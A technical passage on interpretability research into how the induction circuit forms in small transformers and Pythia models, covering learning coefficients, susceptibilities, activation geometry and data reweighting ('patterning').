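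By the end of training, the induction heads had lower coefficients than the multigram heads in their layer. Among those multigram heads, the ones that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher coefficients. This makes sense if the LLC measures information, because one copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

The coefficient also depends on the text used to measure it. The two induction heads had almost the same value on the original training data, but one had a clearly higher value on program code. Removing that head most harmed the model's predictions on repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters, so the head seems to have partly specialised in code.

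The curves for code also suggested that this head formed several thousand steps after the other. To check, the researchers removed each induction head in turn and tracked the model's in-context-learning score. Each time, the improvement that depended on the remaining head came at the time indicated by that head's curve.

Simpler measures recovered some of this. Measuring the loss after removing a head clearly identified the first induction head to form, but not the second. The total curvature of the loss, another common measure of its shape, showed some of the stage boundaries but not the one between LM2 and LM3.

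### Composition before copying

The earliest sign of the circuit appeared in the weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* reports that, in Wang and colleagues' measurements, K-composition between the previous-token heads and the induction heads rose from about step 2,000, and faster from about step 8,500. Most of the change in prefix matching and in-context learning came after step 8,500. The heads were therefore becoming connected for about 6,500 steps, or some 670 million tokens, before the model's behaviour changed much.

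This fits the idea that the circuit's parts improve slowly until they start to help one another. Li had found that K-composition and prefix matching developed in the same window of training in two Pythia models, but the checkpoints were too far apart to rule out that one developed slightly before the other.

Someone watching the model at step 2,000 might still not have recognised an induction circuit. The researchers knew which heads to compare because they had seen what those heads later became. At step 8,500, the two heads that would become previous-token heads were still helping to predict common sequences, so the early connection may at first have served another purpose. The LLC did not signal the circuit either, since step 2,000 falls in the middle of LM2.

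### Does the coefficient explain the change?

Hoogland and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect that the LLC would reveal stages. In Bayesian updating, every possible setting of the weights starts with some probability, which changes as data come in. After *n* samples, most of the probability is near the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

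Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher. The simpler solution has the lower free energy until *n*/ln *n* reaches 10/0.01 = 1,000, at about 9,100 samples. After that, the more accurate solution does. The theory thus predicts sudden moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC as data accumulate.

LM3 doesn't follow this pattern, because the LLC fell during this stage. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Bayesian updating shouldn't have favoured the more complex solution in the first place. Hoogland and colleagues say explaining such stages is an open problem.

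Training also differs from Bayesian updating. An optimiser follows a single path through the weights and can stay on a plateau for a long time even when a much better solution exists. The explanation of the circuit's sudden formation based on the clamping experiments relies on this behaviour and doesn't compare the volumes around different solutions. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet call the assumption that gradient training finds the solutions Bayesian updating favours "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

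Wang and Murfet also provide some evidence for it. They studied small transformers that had to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. The training data contained no badly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the two counts. They looked for training sequences that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other, even though both solutions give the same answer on all of them.

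With added sequences that raised the LLC of the nesting solution, all 100 newly trained models learned to compare counts. Average accuracy on the kind of sequence missing from training fell from 31% to 0.4%. A second change, meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, instead lowered the LLCs of both solutions. It lowered the nesting solution's more, and average accuracy rose to 50%. In both cases, training shifted towards the solution whose LLC had fallen relative to the other. The added sequences could also have changed how easily the models learned each rule through gradient training, so these results support the Bayesian account but don't prove it.

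For the induction circuit, the only evidence is that the LLC and the model's structure changed at about the same times. Hoogland and colleagues leave whether one causes the other to future work. The LLC curve could look the same if the circuit formed for other reasons and changed the shape of the loss as it formed.

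## How does it show in the model's sensitivity to its data?

A head's LLC depends on the text used to estimate it, so we can estimate how the LLC would change if a single token, in a particular context, became slightly more common in the training data. This change is roughly the head's susceptibility to that token, up to a constant factor. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material's magnetisation responds to a weak external field.

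Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Structural Inference* and tried it on the small two-layer model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in context gets 16 susceptibilities. If we use these as coordinates, each token becomes a point in a 16-dimensional space, and the geometry is the shape of the cloud that a large sample of tokens forms.

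Each point is a susceptibility vector, which depends on both the text up to a position and the token that comes next. An activation vector depends only on the text up to that position. At a given layer, "The cat sat on the" has one activation vector at its last position, but it has a different susceptibility vector for each continuation, such as "mat" or "roof".

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, explain why the cloud should have a meaningful shape. They break down next-token probabilities into patterns, each linking certain contexts to certain continuations. A token's susceptibilities are then a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns, with weights that depend on how far each pattern accounts for the token. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore lie close together. Before the model has learned a pattern, its response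 to that pattern should be near zero, so the pattern's tokens should not stand apart from the rest.

### Support and suppression

The estimate uses the same kind of random walk as the LLC. The walk moves only the weights of one head, *C*. At each draw, *L* is the model's average loss, φ<sub>C</sub> is the amount by which *L* exceeds the trained model's loss, and ℓ is the loss on the one token of interest. If that token's share of the data grew by a small amount *h*, the average loss would become *L* + *h*(ℓ − *L*), and the walk would spend less time at weights that predict the token badly. The susceptibility is the rate at which this changes the average of φ<sub>C</sub>, written ⟨φ<sub>C</sub>⟩:

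$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle \varphi_C \rangle}{dh} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi_C,\ \ell - L)$$

As before, *n*β sets how strongly the loss counteracts the noise. The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. It can be computed entirely from walks on the original data, without changing the data or retraining the model.

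Suppose the trained model has an average loss of 2.0, and three draws of a head's weights raise it to 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The table shows what might happen to three tokens.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ<sub>C</sub> | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Loss on a token the head helps to predict | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.027 |
| Loss on a token the head doesn't affect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.007 |
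| Loss on a token the head makes less likely | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | +0.020 |

For the first token, ℓ − *L* is −1.1, −0.7 and −0.3, with a mean of −0.7. The mean of φ<sub>C</sub> is 0.2. The susceptibility is therefore:

$$\chi = -\frac{(-0.1)(-0.4) + (0)(0) + (0.1)(0.4)}{3} \approx -0.027$$

A negative value means that when a change to the head harms the model in general, it harms the prediction of this token even more. We would expect this if the head helps the model predict the token. The same changes make the last token more likely, so the intact head must have been suppressing it, directly or by favouring other tokens.

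A positive susceptibility means only that a token depends on the head less than the average token does. The head has no effect on the middle token, but that token's susceptibility is slightly positive because predictions got worse on average and the prediction of this token didn't.

Baker and colleagues' actual estimate also differs a little from a covariance, because they take the average of ℓ − *L* from a second walk, in which all the model's weights move. If this average were −0.6 for the first token instead of −0.7, the estimate would rise by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, to about −0.007. The second walk is the same for every head, so it tends to shift all the heads' values for a token in the same direction. This may partly explain why the heads' responses are so similar.

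### The circuit as a principal component

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text, including patents, legal opinions and program code. They put all the heads on the same scale by subtracting each head's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Then they calculated the cloud's principal components separately for each layer. Each component gives every head a weight, called the head's loading.

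The first component (PC1) has similar loadings on all heads, so it describes a response the heads share. It accounts for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. Word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns tend to have positive values on it, while word starts and spaces tend to have negative ones.

The second component (PC2) divides the heads into two groups, with positive loadings on heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 and negative loadings on all the others. The first number in each label is the layer and the second is the head within that layer, both counted from zero. In their work on separate LLCs for each head, Wang and colleagues had already found that the model's two induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7, and that its previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4. The heads with positive loadings are therefore the known circuit plus 0:5, the current-token head.

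The standard account of induction does not include a current-token head, but head 0:5 may contribute to the induction heads' queries, like the extra first-layer heads that Redwood Research found in another model.

Three more training runs gave the equivalent result, although the circuit used different heads in each.

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
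| Seed 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Seed 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Seed 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| Seed 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

PC2 was bound to have both positive and negative loadings. Principal components are at right angles to one another, so if PC1 has nearly equal loadings on all heads, the loadings of PC2 must add up to roughly zero. The evidence is which heads have positive loadings and which have negative ones. There are 56 ways to choose three heads out of eight and 28 ways to choose two, so a random choice of this size would match the circuit in seed 1 once in 1,568 tries on average. Chance is very unlikely to have produced a match in all four runs.

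Tokens in induction patterns dominate the negative end of PC2, and word endings dominate the positive end. When a token's value is negative and a head's loading is positive, the susceptibility is more negative. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit supports induction patterns while the remaining heads suppress them, and that the roles reverse for word endings.

Baker and colleagues count a pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second token normally follows the first no more than 5% of the time. The other heads in the second layer mainly help predict common sequences, so they will usually favour a different continuation, which may be why they suppress the pattern. In a patent that repeats the phrase "Prior Art", for example, some heads' susceptibilities rise at the repeats. Average susceptibilities also rise with the length of the preceding text, fastest in these second-layer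 heads. Baker and colleagues point out that a longer text contains more pairs that could be repeated, but they don't have a full explanation.

Other measures don't confirm this interpretation. For the heads and texts that Baker and colleagues compared, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with how much its loss changed when they removed the head. Susceptibilities also had no simple relation to the heads' direct effects on the logits. They take the weak correlation with ablation as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. They may be right, but the weak correlation also means that we can't use ablations to check whether a given head supports or suppresses a given token.

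### How the cloud changes during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues plotted the cloud at four training checkpoints with UMAP, a method that shows high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions. They used 260,000 tokens from 13 collections and combined the heads of both layers.

| Step | Stage ending around then | The cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | LM1 | Long and thin, with different kinds of token mixed together |
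| 9,000 | LM3 | Word starts and word endings have moved towards opposite ends, but induction patterns are not yet separate |
| 17,500 | LM4 | Thicker, with induction patterns along one side |
| 49,900 | LM5 | Clearly sorted by kind of token, with induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other |

At step 900, PC1 accounts for 98.81% of the variance. By the end of training, its share has fallen to 95.19%, and PC2 accounts for 2.62%. Because variance is a squared distance, the cloud is then about six times as long as it is wide, measured in standard deviations.

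The clearest change occurs between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads' prefix-matching scores also rise. Induction patterns separate from other tokens along PC2, and PC2's share of the variance among induction tokens increases from 2.3% to 6.4%. The spread of these tokens along PC2, relative to their overall spread, therefore grows by a factor of about 1.7.

A simplified example with two heads, one in the circuit and one outside it, shows why the circuit changes the cloud in this way. Suppose that before the circuit forms, each token gets the same response from both heads. The tokens then have coordinates such as (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2), all on one line. Suppose that afterwards, an induction pattern gets 0.7 from the circuit head and 1.3 from the other head, while a word ending gets 1.3 and 0.7. Both tokens still average 1, so they are at the same place along the line but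 on opposite sides of it. Many such tokens make the cloud thicker.

Both responses to the induction pattern are positive in this example, as in the real model, where Wang and Murfet report that every head's average susceptibility to induction patterns is positive before standardisation. Since the heads differ only in magnitude, a positive value cannot always mean suppression, or the induction heads would be suppressing the tokens they predict. The circuit supports induction patterns only relative to the heads' shared response. That shared response could come partly from the walk in which all weights move, since induction requires several heads to work together and may be disrupted more than most predictions when all of them change at once.

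Wang and Murfet therefore describe PC2 as the balance between the circuit and the rest of the model, rather than the circuit alone. In the cloud that combines both layers, PC2 also reflects a difference between the layers. First-layer heads mostly have positive loadings and second-layer heads negative ones, so sorting all 16 heads by sign would separate the layers rather than identify the circuit. The circuit is still visible within each layer, because the previous-token and current-token heads have the highest loadings in the first layer and the induction heads have the least negative loadings in the second.

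Wang and colleagues also averaged the susceptibilities of all induction patterns at many more checkpoints, because four pictures are too few to date the change precisely. These averages were small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began to rise rapidly sometime before step 10,000. K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads followed much the same course. The susceptibilities therefore seem to respond to the early connection between the heads, well before most of the change in prefix matching.

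### How far can we trust the map?

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, here 45, then arranges the points in two or three dimensions to keep linked points close. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that such methods are designed to preserve neighbours, not overall distances. The length and thickness of the plotted cloud and the gaps between its parts therefore don't measure distances in the original data.

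Biologists use such maps to picture which genes are active in which cells, so they have argued about them for years. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved the original distances about as well as UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that those measures were inadequate. They showed that the usual maps preserve useful information about neighbourhoods and cell types, but agreed that the maps do not preserve distances.

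Even clearly visible groups can be misleading. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compares UMAP's picture of real cell data with its picture of an artificial dataset whose points are all almost equally far apart. The two pictures look much the same, although the positions of the clusters differ. UMAP can also distort neighbourhoods. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* applies it to 10,000 points from a scan of a mammoth skeleton, whose true shape is easy to see, and flags 425 neighbourhoods that the map may have broken up.

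To guard against such errors, Wang and colleagues redrew the cloud with neighbour settings from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000, and disregarded any feature that didn't appear every time. This protects against artefacts of one setting, but a feature could appear at every setting and still be a distortion. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) reports that, in tests on other data, raising the number of neighbours from 5 to 500 hardly changed how faithfully UMAP preserved the overall layout.

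The results on induction don't depend on UMAP. The loadings, the shares of variance and the average susceptibilities all come from the original 16 coordinates. So does a plot of how tokens are distributed along PC2, in which induction patterns move away from the rest between steps 9,000 and 17,500. A plot of the first three principal components also separates them. UMAP was more useful for showing a structure that seems to count spaces, which doesn't appear in the three-component plot. Gordon and colleagues call UMAP's role in their work "purely illustrative" and base no claims on it alone.

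### A small component and a known circuit

When Baker and colleagues analysed the layers separately, PC2 explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, where the cloud of points is about 16 times as long as it is wide. A component with a small share can still matter, since induction patterns make up a minority of tokens and PC1 describes something that all heads have in common, but a direction this weak could easily reflect noise.

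Several checks suggest that it doesn't. The loadings changed little when Baker and colleagues drew ten different samples of tokens, and the same kind of grouping appeared in all four training runs. When Wang and Murfet retrained the model with strong induction patterns removed from the loss, PC2's share was 0.98%, compared with 2.96% in an unmodified run.

Baker and colleagues got a less clear result from a separate analysis, which used the heads' susceptibilities to whole collections of text, rather than single tokens, at 29 checkpoints. One component picked out the six second-layer heads that mainly predict common sequences, and another picked out the two induction heads, which confirms that the two kinds of head respond differently. But no single component contained the whole circuit, and heads 0:1 and 0:5 stood out on different components.

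All these results depend on the random walk making only small changes to the trained weights. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that in Pythia 1B, standard settings move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. If the spring that pulls the weights back is made strong enough to prevent this, the estimates depend almost entirely on the spring and hardly at all on the model. The size of the changes therefore has to be checked, though the finding doesn't show that the walks failed in a model hundreds of times smaller.

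Baker and colleagues name the sampler as their main limitation. They used only 100 draws in each of four walks, and successive draws are correlated. Wang and Murfet later took 300 smaller steps per walk in the same model and got similar shares, 95.75% for PC1 and 2.24% for PC2. The result is therefore not very sensitive to step size, though both sets of walks used the same spring.

The token categories are another limitation. Finding the principal components doesn't require any categories, but people chose the categories used to interpret the components, including induction patterns, word endings and spacing. They also set the 5% limit for an uncommon pair and excluded common tokens such as "the" and the comma. A component that reflected a pattern outside the list would have looked like an odd mixture of the listed patterns. After removing the response that all heads share, Gordon and colleagues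 avoid this problem by grouping nearby points without preset categories, though they still have to interpret the groups.

Most importantly, the researchers had labels for the heads before they calculated any susceptibilities, so they could recognise the circuit in PC2 immediately. A fairer test of discovery would be to give the loadings and the extreme tokens to someone who had never heard of induction.

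Wang and Murfet coloured a biology abstract by each token's value on PC2. Rare terms such as "cytosolic phospholipase" had the most strongly negative values, but only from their second appearance onward. A careful reader might well guess from this that the component has to do with repetition, and the loadings would suggest which five heads to examine. The reader would still have to study the heads' attention and weights to find out that one head passes on the previous token and another uses it to find a match.

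## How does it show in the model's activations?

Activations are the vectors a model computes while it reads a text. If researchers run a model on many texts and record one head's output at the same position in each, they get a cloud of points. The cloud's geometry is the directions in which it extends and the number of dimensions it effectively fills. A head in Pythia 1B has 256 dimensions available, but if it always outputs nearly the same vector, it effectively uses only one. Researchers can measure this geometry just by running the model normally, whereas susceptibilities require random changes to the weights.

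### Counting a head's directions

Xu measured the effective number of dimensions in the same three models whose induction heads appeared and changed over training. On the same A B … A test texts, a head's outputs at the final A form a matrix with a row for each of the 2,000 texts. Its singular values σ<sub>i</sub> measure how far the outputs extend in different directions. The participation ratio is:

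$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The sum in the first formula, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares *p<sub>i</sub>*. The table gives the ratio for two small spectra.

| | Concentrated | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Squares | 100, 1, 1, 1 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Shares | 0.971 and three of 0.0097 | 0.25 each |
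| Entropy | 0.16 | 1.39 |
| Participation ratio | 1.18 | 4 |

(Physicists more often use the name for 1/Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*², which would give 1.06 and 4.)

A head that attends to the start marker in every text outputs the same vector each time, so its ratio is 1. The ratio should be much higher for a head that copies B, because it outputs a different vector for each B.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes a small model, one of six, that learned to retrieve a code word. As it learned, the ratios of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to about 22. Xu selected these heads by their ratios alone, and they gave the code word at least 42 times as much attention as they gave other positions. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer did not lower it. But Xu had to know the task to write the test texts and choose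 which position to measure.

### Does the ratio rise before induction appears?

At the end of training, head 4 in layer 4 is Pythia 1B's strongest induction head. Xu's threshold for a strong induction head is a selectivity of 50.

| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
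| 6.3 | 48.1 | 172 |
| 21 | 35.6 | 151 |
| 80 | 26.4 | 148 |
| 300 | 28.3 | 182 |

The ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, but the head first passed the induction threshold at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. Xu describes this as a lead of about 12-fold in tokens. The lead could be as small as twofold, because the head could have passed the threshold at any point after 1.07 billion tokens. If this was the head that Xu found with a selectivity of 125 at 2.1 billion tokens, the lead was at most fourfold, measured from the 0.54-billion-token checkpoint.

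It is also unclear whether the first rise had anything to do with induction. At 0.54 billion tokens the head attended less to B than to other positions, so something else must have made its output varied. The ratio then halved before rising to its maximum at the checkpoint where the head first counted as a strong induction head. If only this second rise reflects induction, the data show no lead. By the end of training the ratio was back to 28, about the same as at 0.54 billion tokens, although the head behaved very differently.

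Xu reports that in all ten heads examined (three in Pythia 1B, three in OLMo 1B and four in OLMoE), the ratio was high by the time the head reached the induction threshold. It typically became high one or two checkpoints earlier. In OLMoE, however, two of the four heads had already passed the threshold at the first published checkpoint, so we can't tell which change came first. In heads that later lost the induction pattern, the ratio rose and fell with the head's selectivity, which is some further evidence of a connection.

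A high ratio suggests that a head has specialised, but doesn't show what it has specialised in. In previous-token heads, the ratio rose at the same checkpoint as the attention pattern appeared, while in heads that became attention sinks, it rose two to four checkpoints earlier. A rising ratio alone therefore couldn't show whether a head was about to start copying or ignoring the text.

A high ratio doesn't always reflect learning either. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that first-layer heads in Pythia models start at about 60, because untrained heads spread their attention over many random tokens, and then fall to between 2 and 30. To avoid selecting such heads, Xu ranks heads by how long their ratio stays high:

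$$I = \sum_t \max(\mathrm{PR}_t - 1,\ 0)\;\Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

Of the top 30 heads by this ratio in the 124-million-parameter model, 14 attended to the current token, nine were previous-token heads, only five were induction heads, and two fitted no category. In Pythia 410M, only three of the 11 strong induction heads were in the top 30. The ratio can narrow a search, but Xu still needs an attention test, devised in advance, to identify each kind of head.

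### Expansion and compression in whole models

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) applied the same entropy formula to whole models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They ran checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 on 15,000 web texts and took the last layer's vector at the final token of each text. They subtracted the average vector, a step that isn't in Xu's formula, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Xu's.

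The loss fell almost steadily during training, but the effective number of dimensions changed in three phases. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, and at that stage the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. It then grew two- or threefold, and later shrank as the variance became concentrated in the strongest directions. Li and colleagues found this sequence in both families of models, in the middle and last layers.

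They also compared the models' predictions with those of a program that finds the longest ending of the current text that also appears in the training data, then counts what followed it there. For 89% of predictions, this ending was five tokens or shorter. The models agreed most with the program late in the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly during compression.

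Li and colleagues don't place induction heads in any of these phases. Their measure of memorisation doesn't place them indirectly either, because it concerns phrases from the training data, while an induction head uses the current text. The circuit forms so early in Pythia's training that it probably appears near the end of the initial collapse or early in the expansion, but this is a guess based on rough dates.

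The phases may not depend on any attention circuit. Li and colleagues reproduced all three in a small linear model without attention. This required only that some classes be more common than others and that the model have fewer internal dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

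The strongest directions also aren't necessarily the most useful. When the researchers removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia 1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A circuit could therefore matter a lot to a model's predictions while barely changing the model's effective number of dimensions.

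### Following features across checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, looked for individual features and followed them through training. They used 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and studied one middle layer in each. Their method, called a crosscoder, learns a single list of features for all the checkpoints:

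$$f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_\theta W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}$$

Here *a*<sup>θ</sup>(*x*) is the activation vector for token *x* at checkpoint θ, and *f*(*x*) lists how strongly each feature is active. The function σ sets weak activations to zero, so only a few features are active at once. All checkpoints share the same *f*(*x*), but each has its own matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub><sup>θ</sup>, with one column per feature. The length of a column measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint, and a change in the column's direction between checkpoints shows that the feature has rotated.

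Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Around this step, features also turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, then rotated more slowly for the rest of training.

Ge and colleagues divide training into two phases at about this point. The model first learns mostly how common individual tokens and pairs of tokens are in the language as a whole, then develops more specific features. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* reports that prefix matching developed in two small Pythia models during a period that includes this turning point, though the overlap doesn't show that the circuit caused the change.

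Individual induction features appeared mostly in the second phase. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that depend on the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which are active at the second A in A B … A and help predict B, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or about 21 to 210 billion tokens. The first induction heads in the smaller Pythia models appeared much earlier.

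The dates don't necessarily conflict, because an induction feature isn't an induction head. The heads may already be copying tokens when the model starts to develop separate features for particular repeated patterns. This would fit the wide range of dates, but Ge and colleagues didn't compare the features with the heads in the same model. Their results support the usual order, in which previous-token information appears before induction, but don't show when the circuit formed.

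Features also seem to last. Most were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints, whereas some of Xu's strongest early induction heads lost their pattern completely. These results are compatible because a feature can persist while the heads that supply its information change. In the 160-million-parameter model, Ge and colleagues could disrupt or restore performance on an induction task by removing or keeping a few tens of the 98,304 features.

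Features can keep changing after performance levels off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints from early and late in training and found that detectors for grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular tokens, even after accuracy on grammar tasks had stopped improving.

### Change within a single prompt

Activations can also rearrange while a trained model reads one long prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, so this differs from a circuit forming during training, even when both look sudden on a graph.

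Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by moving at random from one word to a neighbouring one. The model never saw the grid. They averaged each word's activation vectors over the most recent 50 tokens. After enough text, the 16 averages resembled the grid when plotted on their first two principal components.

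When the days of the week were placed on a ring in scrambled order, the model learned to follow the new order, but the first two components of its activations still showed the normal one. The new order appeared in the third and fourth components.

Park and colleagues measured the rearrangement with a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

*A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the average vector for word *i*. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model got much better at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to make predictions.

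*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the two words must be neighbours, so an induction head that predicts "bird" after "apple" always gives a valid answer. To test this, the researchers removed heads from the same model and measured how much probability it gave to valid next words.

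| Heads removed | Probability on valid words | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Guessing evenly among the 16 words would give about 0.2, so the model did poorly without its induction heads even though the grid was still there. Having the grid therefore isn't enough to solve the task.

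The grid itself could come from previous-token heads, because the previous word in this task is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector then contains a mixture of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

*N*(*i*) is the set of word *i*'s neighbours. Suppose ten words lie on a ring, and their original vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Every pair starts at a squared distance of 2. After one round of mixing, the squared distance is 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart and 3 for all others. The mixed vectors therefore reflect the ring, although no step computes the ring's shape. When the researchers applied one round of mixing to 16 random vectors, the grid appeared in the first two principal components.

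Park and colleagues considered whether the model was simply copying neighbours from the prompt. They rejected this because accuracy rose more slowly than it would for a model that copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice. With 16 words, their formula for copying after one sighting gives 99.8% accuracy after 100 tokens, while the model took about 1,000 tokens to reach 90%. But real induction heads don't copy perfectly. In the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues constructed, for example, confidence grows gradually as matches accumulate. The slower improvement therefore rules out perfect copying, but it doesn't rule out induction.

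The explanation for the grid is less complete. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Real heads also transform the previous word's vector before adding it, which the mixing formula leaves out. The experiments show that the grid depends on previous-token heads, but they don't show that these heads produce it alone.

The model may still make some use of the grid. In a preliminary experiment, Park and colleagues changed the words' positions along the main components, and this affected the model's ability to predict valid next words. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models often can't use such structures flexibly in other tasks, even when their activations clearly contain them.

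## Can it be grown or suppressed on purpose?

The second principal component of the susceptibilities correlates with the induction circuit. To test whether the link is more than a correlation, Wang and Murfet changed the training data along that component, which should change the circuit if the component really belongs to it. They call this approach patterning and describe it as the reverse of interpretability. They start from a structure they want and look for training data that would produce it.

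### From data to response and back

A susceptibility measures how one head responds when one token in context becomes slightly more common in the training data. Suppose we change the shares of many tokens at once and list the changes in a vector *dh*. Let μ contain one number per head, the average excess loss from the random walk divided by the constant *n*β. For small changes, the effects simply add up:

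$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

The matrix χ has a row for each head and a column for each token. Take the earlier example of two heads, one in the circuit and one outside it, and two tokens, one in an induction pattern and one that ends a word:

$$\begin{pmatrix} d\mu_{\text{circuit}} \\ d\mu_{\text{other}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 1.3 \\ 1.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dh_{\text{induction}} \\ dh_{\text{ending}} \end{pmatrix}$$

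If the induction pattern's share grows by 0.1 and the word ending's share shrinks by 0.1, the circuit head's number changes by 0.07 − 0.13 = −0.06 and the other head's by +0.06. To find the data change for a response we want, we invert the matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} dh_{\text{induction}} \\ dh_{\text{ending}} \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{1.2}\begin{pmatrix} -0.7 & 1.3 \\ 1.3 & -0.7 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.06 \\ 0.06 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ -0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

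Some responses need a larger change in the data than others. Raising both heads' numbers by 0.06 requires raising each share by only 0.03, while moving the numbers 0.06 in opposite directions requires changing the shares by 0.1.

A real matrix has far more tokens than heads, so many data changes produce the same response. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest, measured by the sum of its squares. To find it, they split χ into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across heads, *u*, with a pattern across tokens, *v*, and has a strength σ. The rule is then:

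$$dh = \frac{u_1 \cdot d\mu}{\sigma_1}\,v_1 + \frac{u_2 \cdot d\mu}{\sigma_2}\,v_2 + \dots$$

Each numerator is a dot product, and the sum leaves out modes with zero strength. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, point out two limits. If no change in the data can produce the wanted response, the rule only gives the closest achievable one. The rule also amplifies the weakest modes because it divides by σ, so in practice researchers have to drop them or reduce their influence.

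If we want a response only in the second mode, the sum has one term, *v*<sub>2</sub>/σ<sub>2</sub>. To change the induction circuit, we should therefore reweight tokens according to their values on the second component. The inversion adds little here, since the component already gives the direction of the change and the experimenters choose its size.

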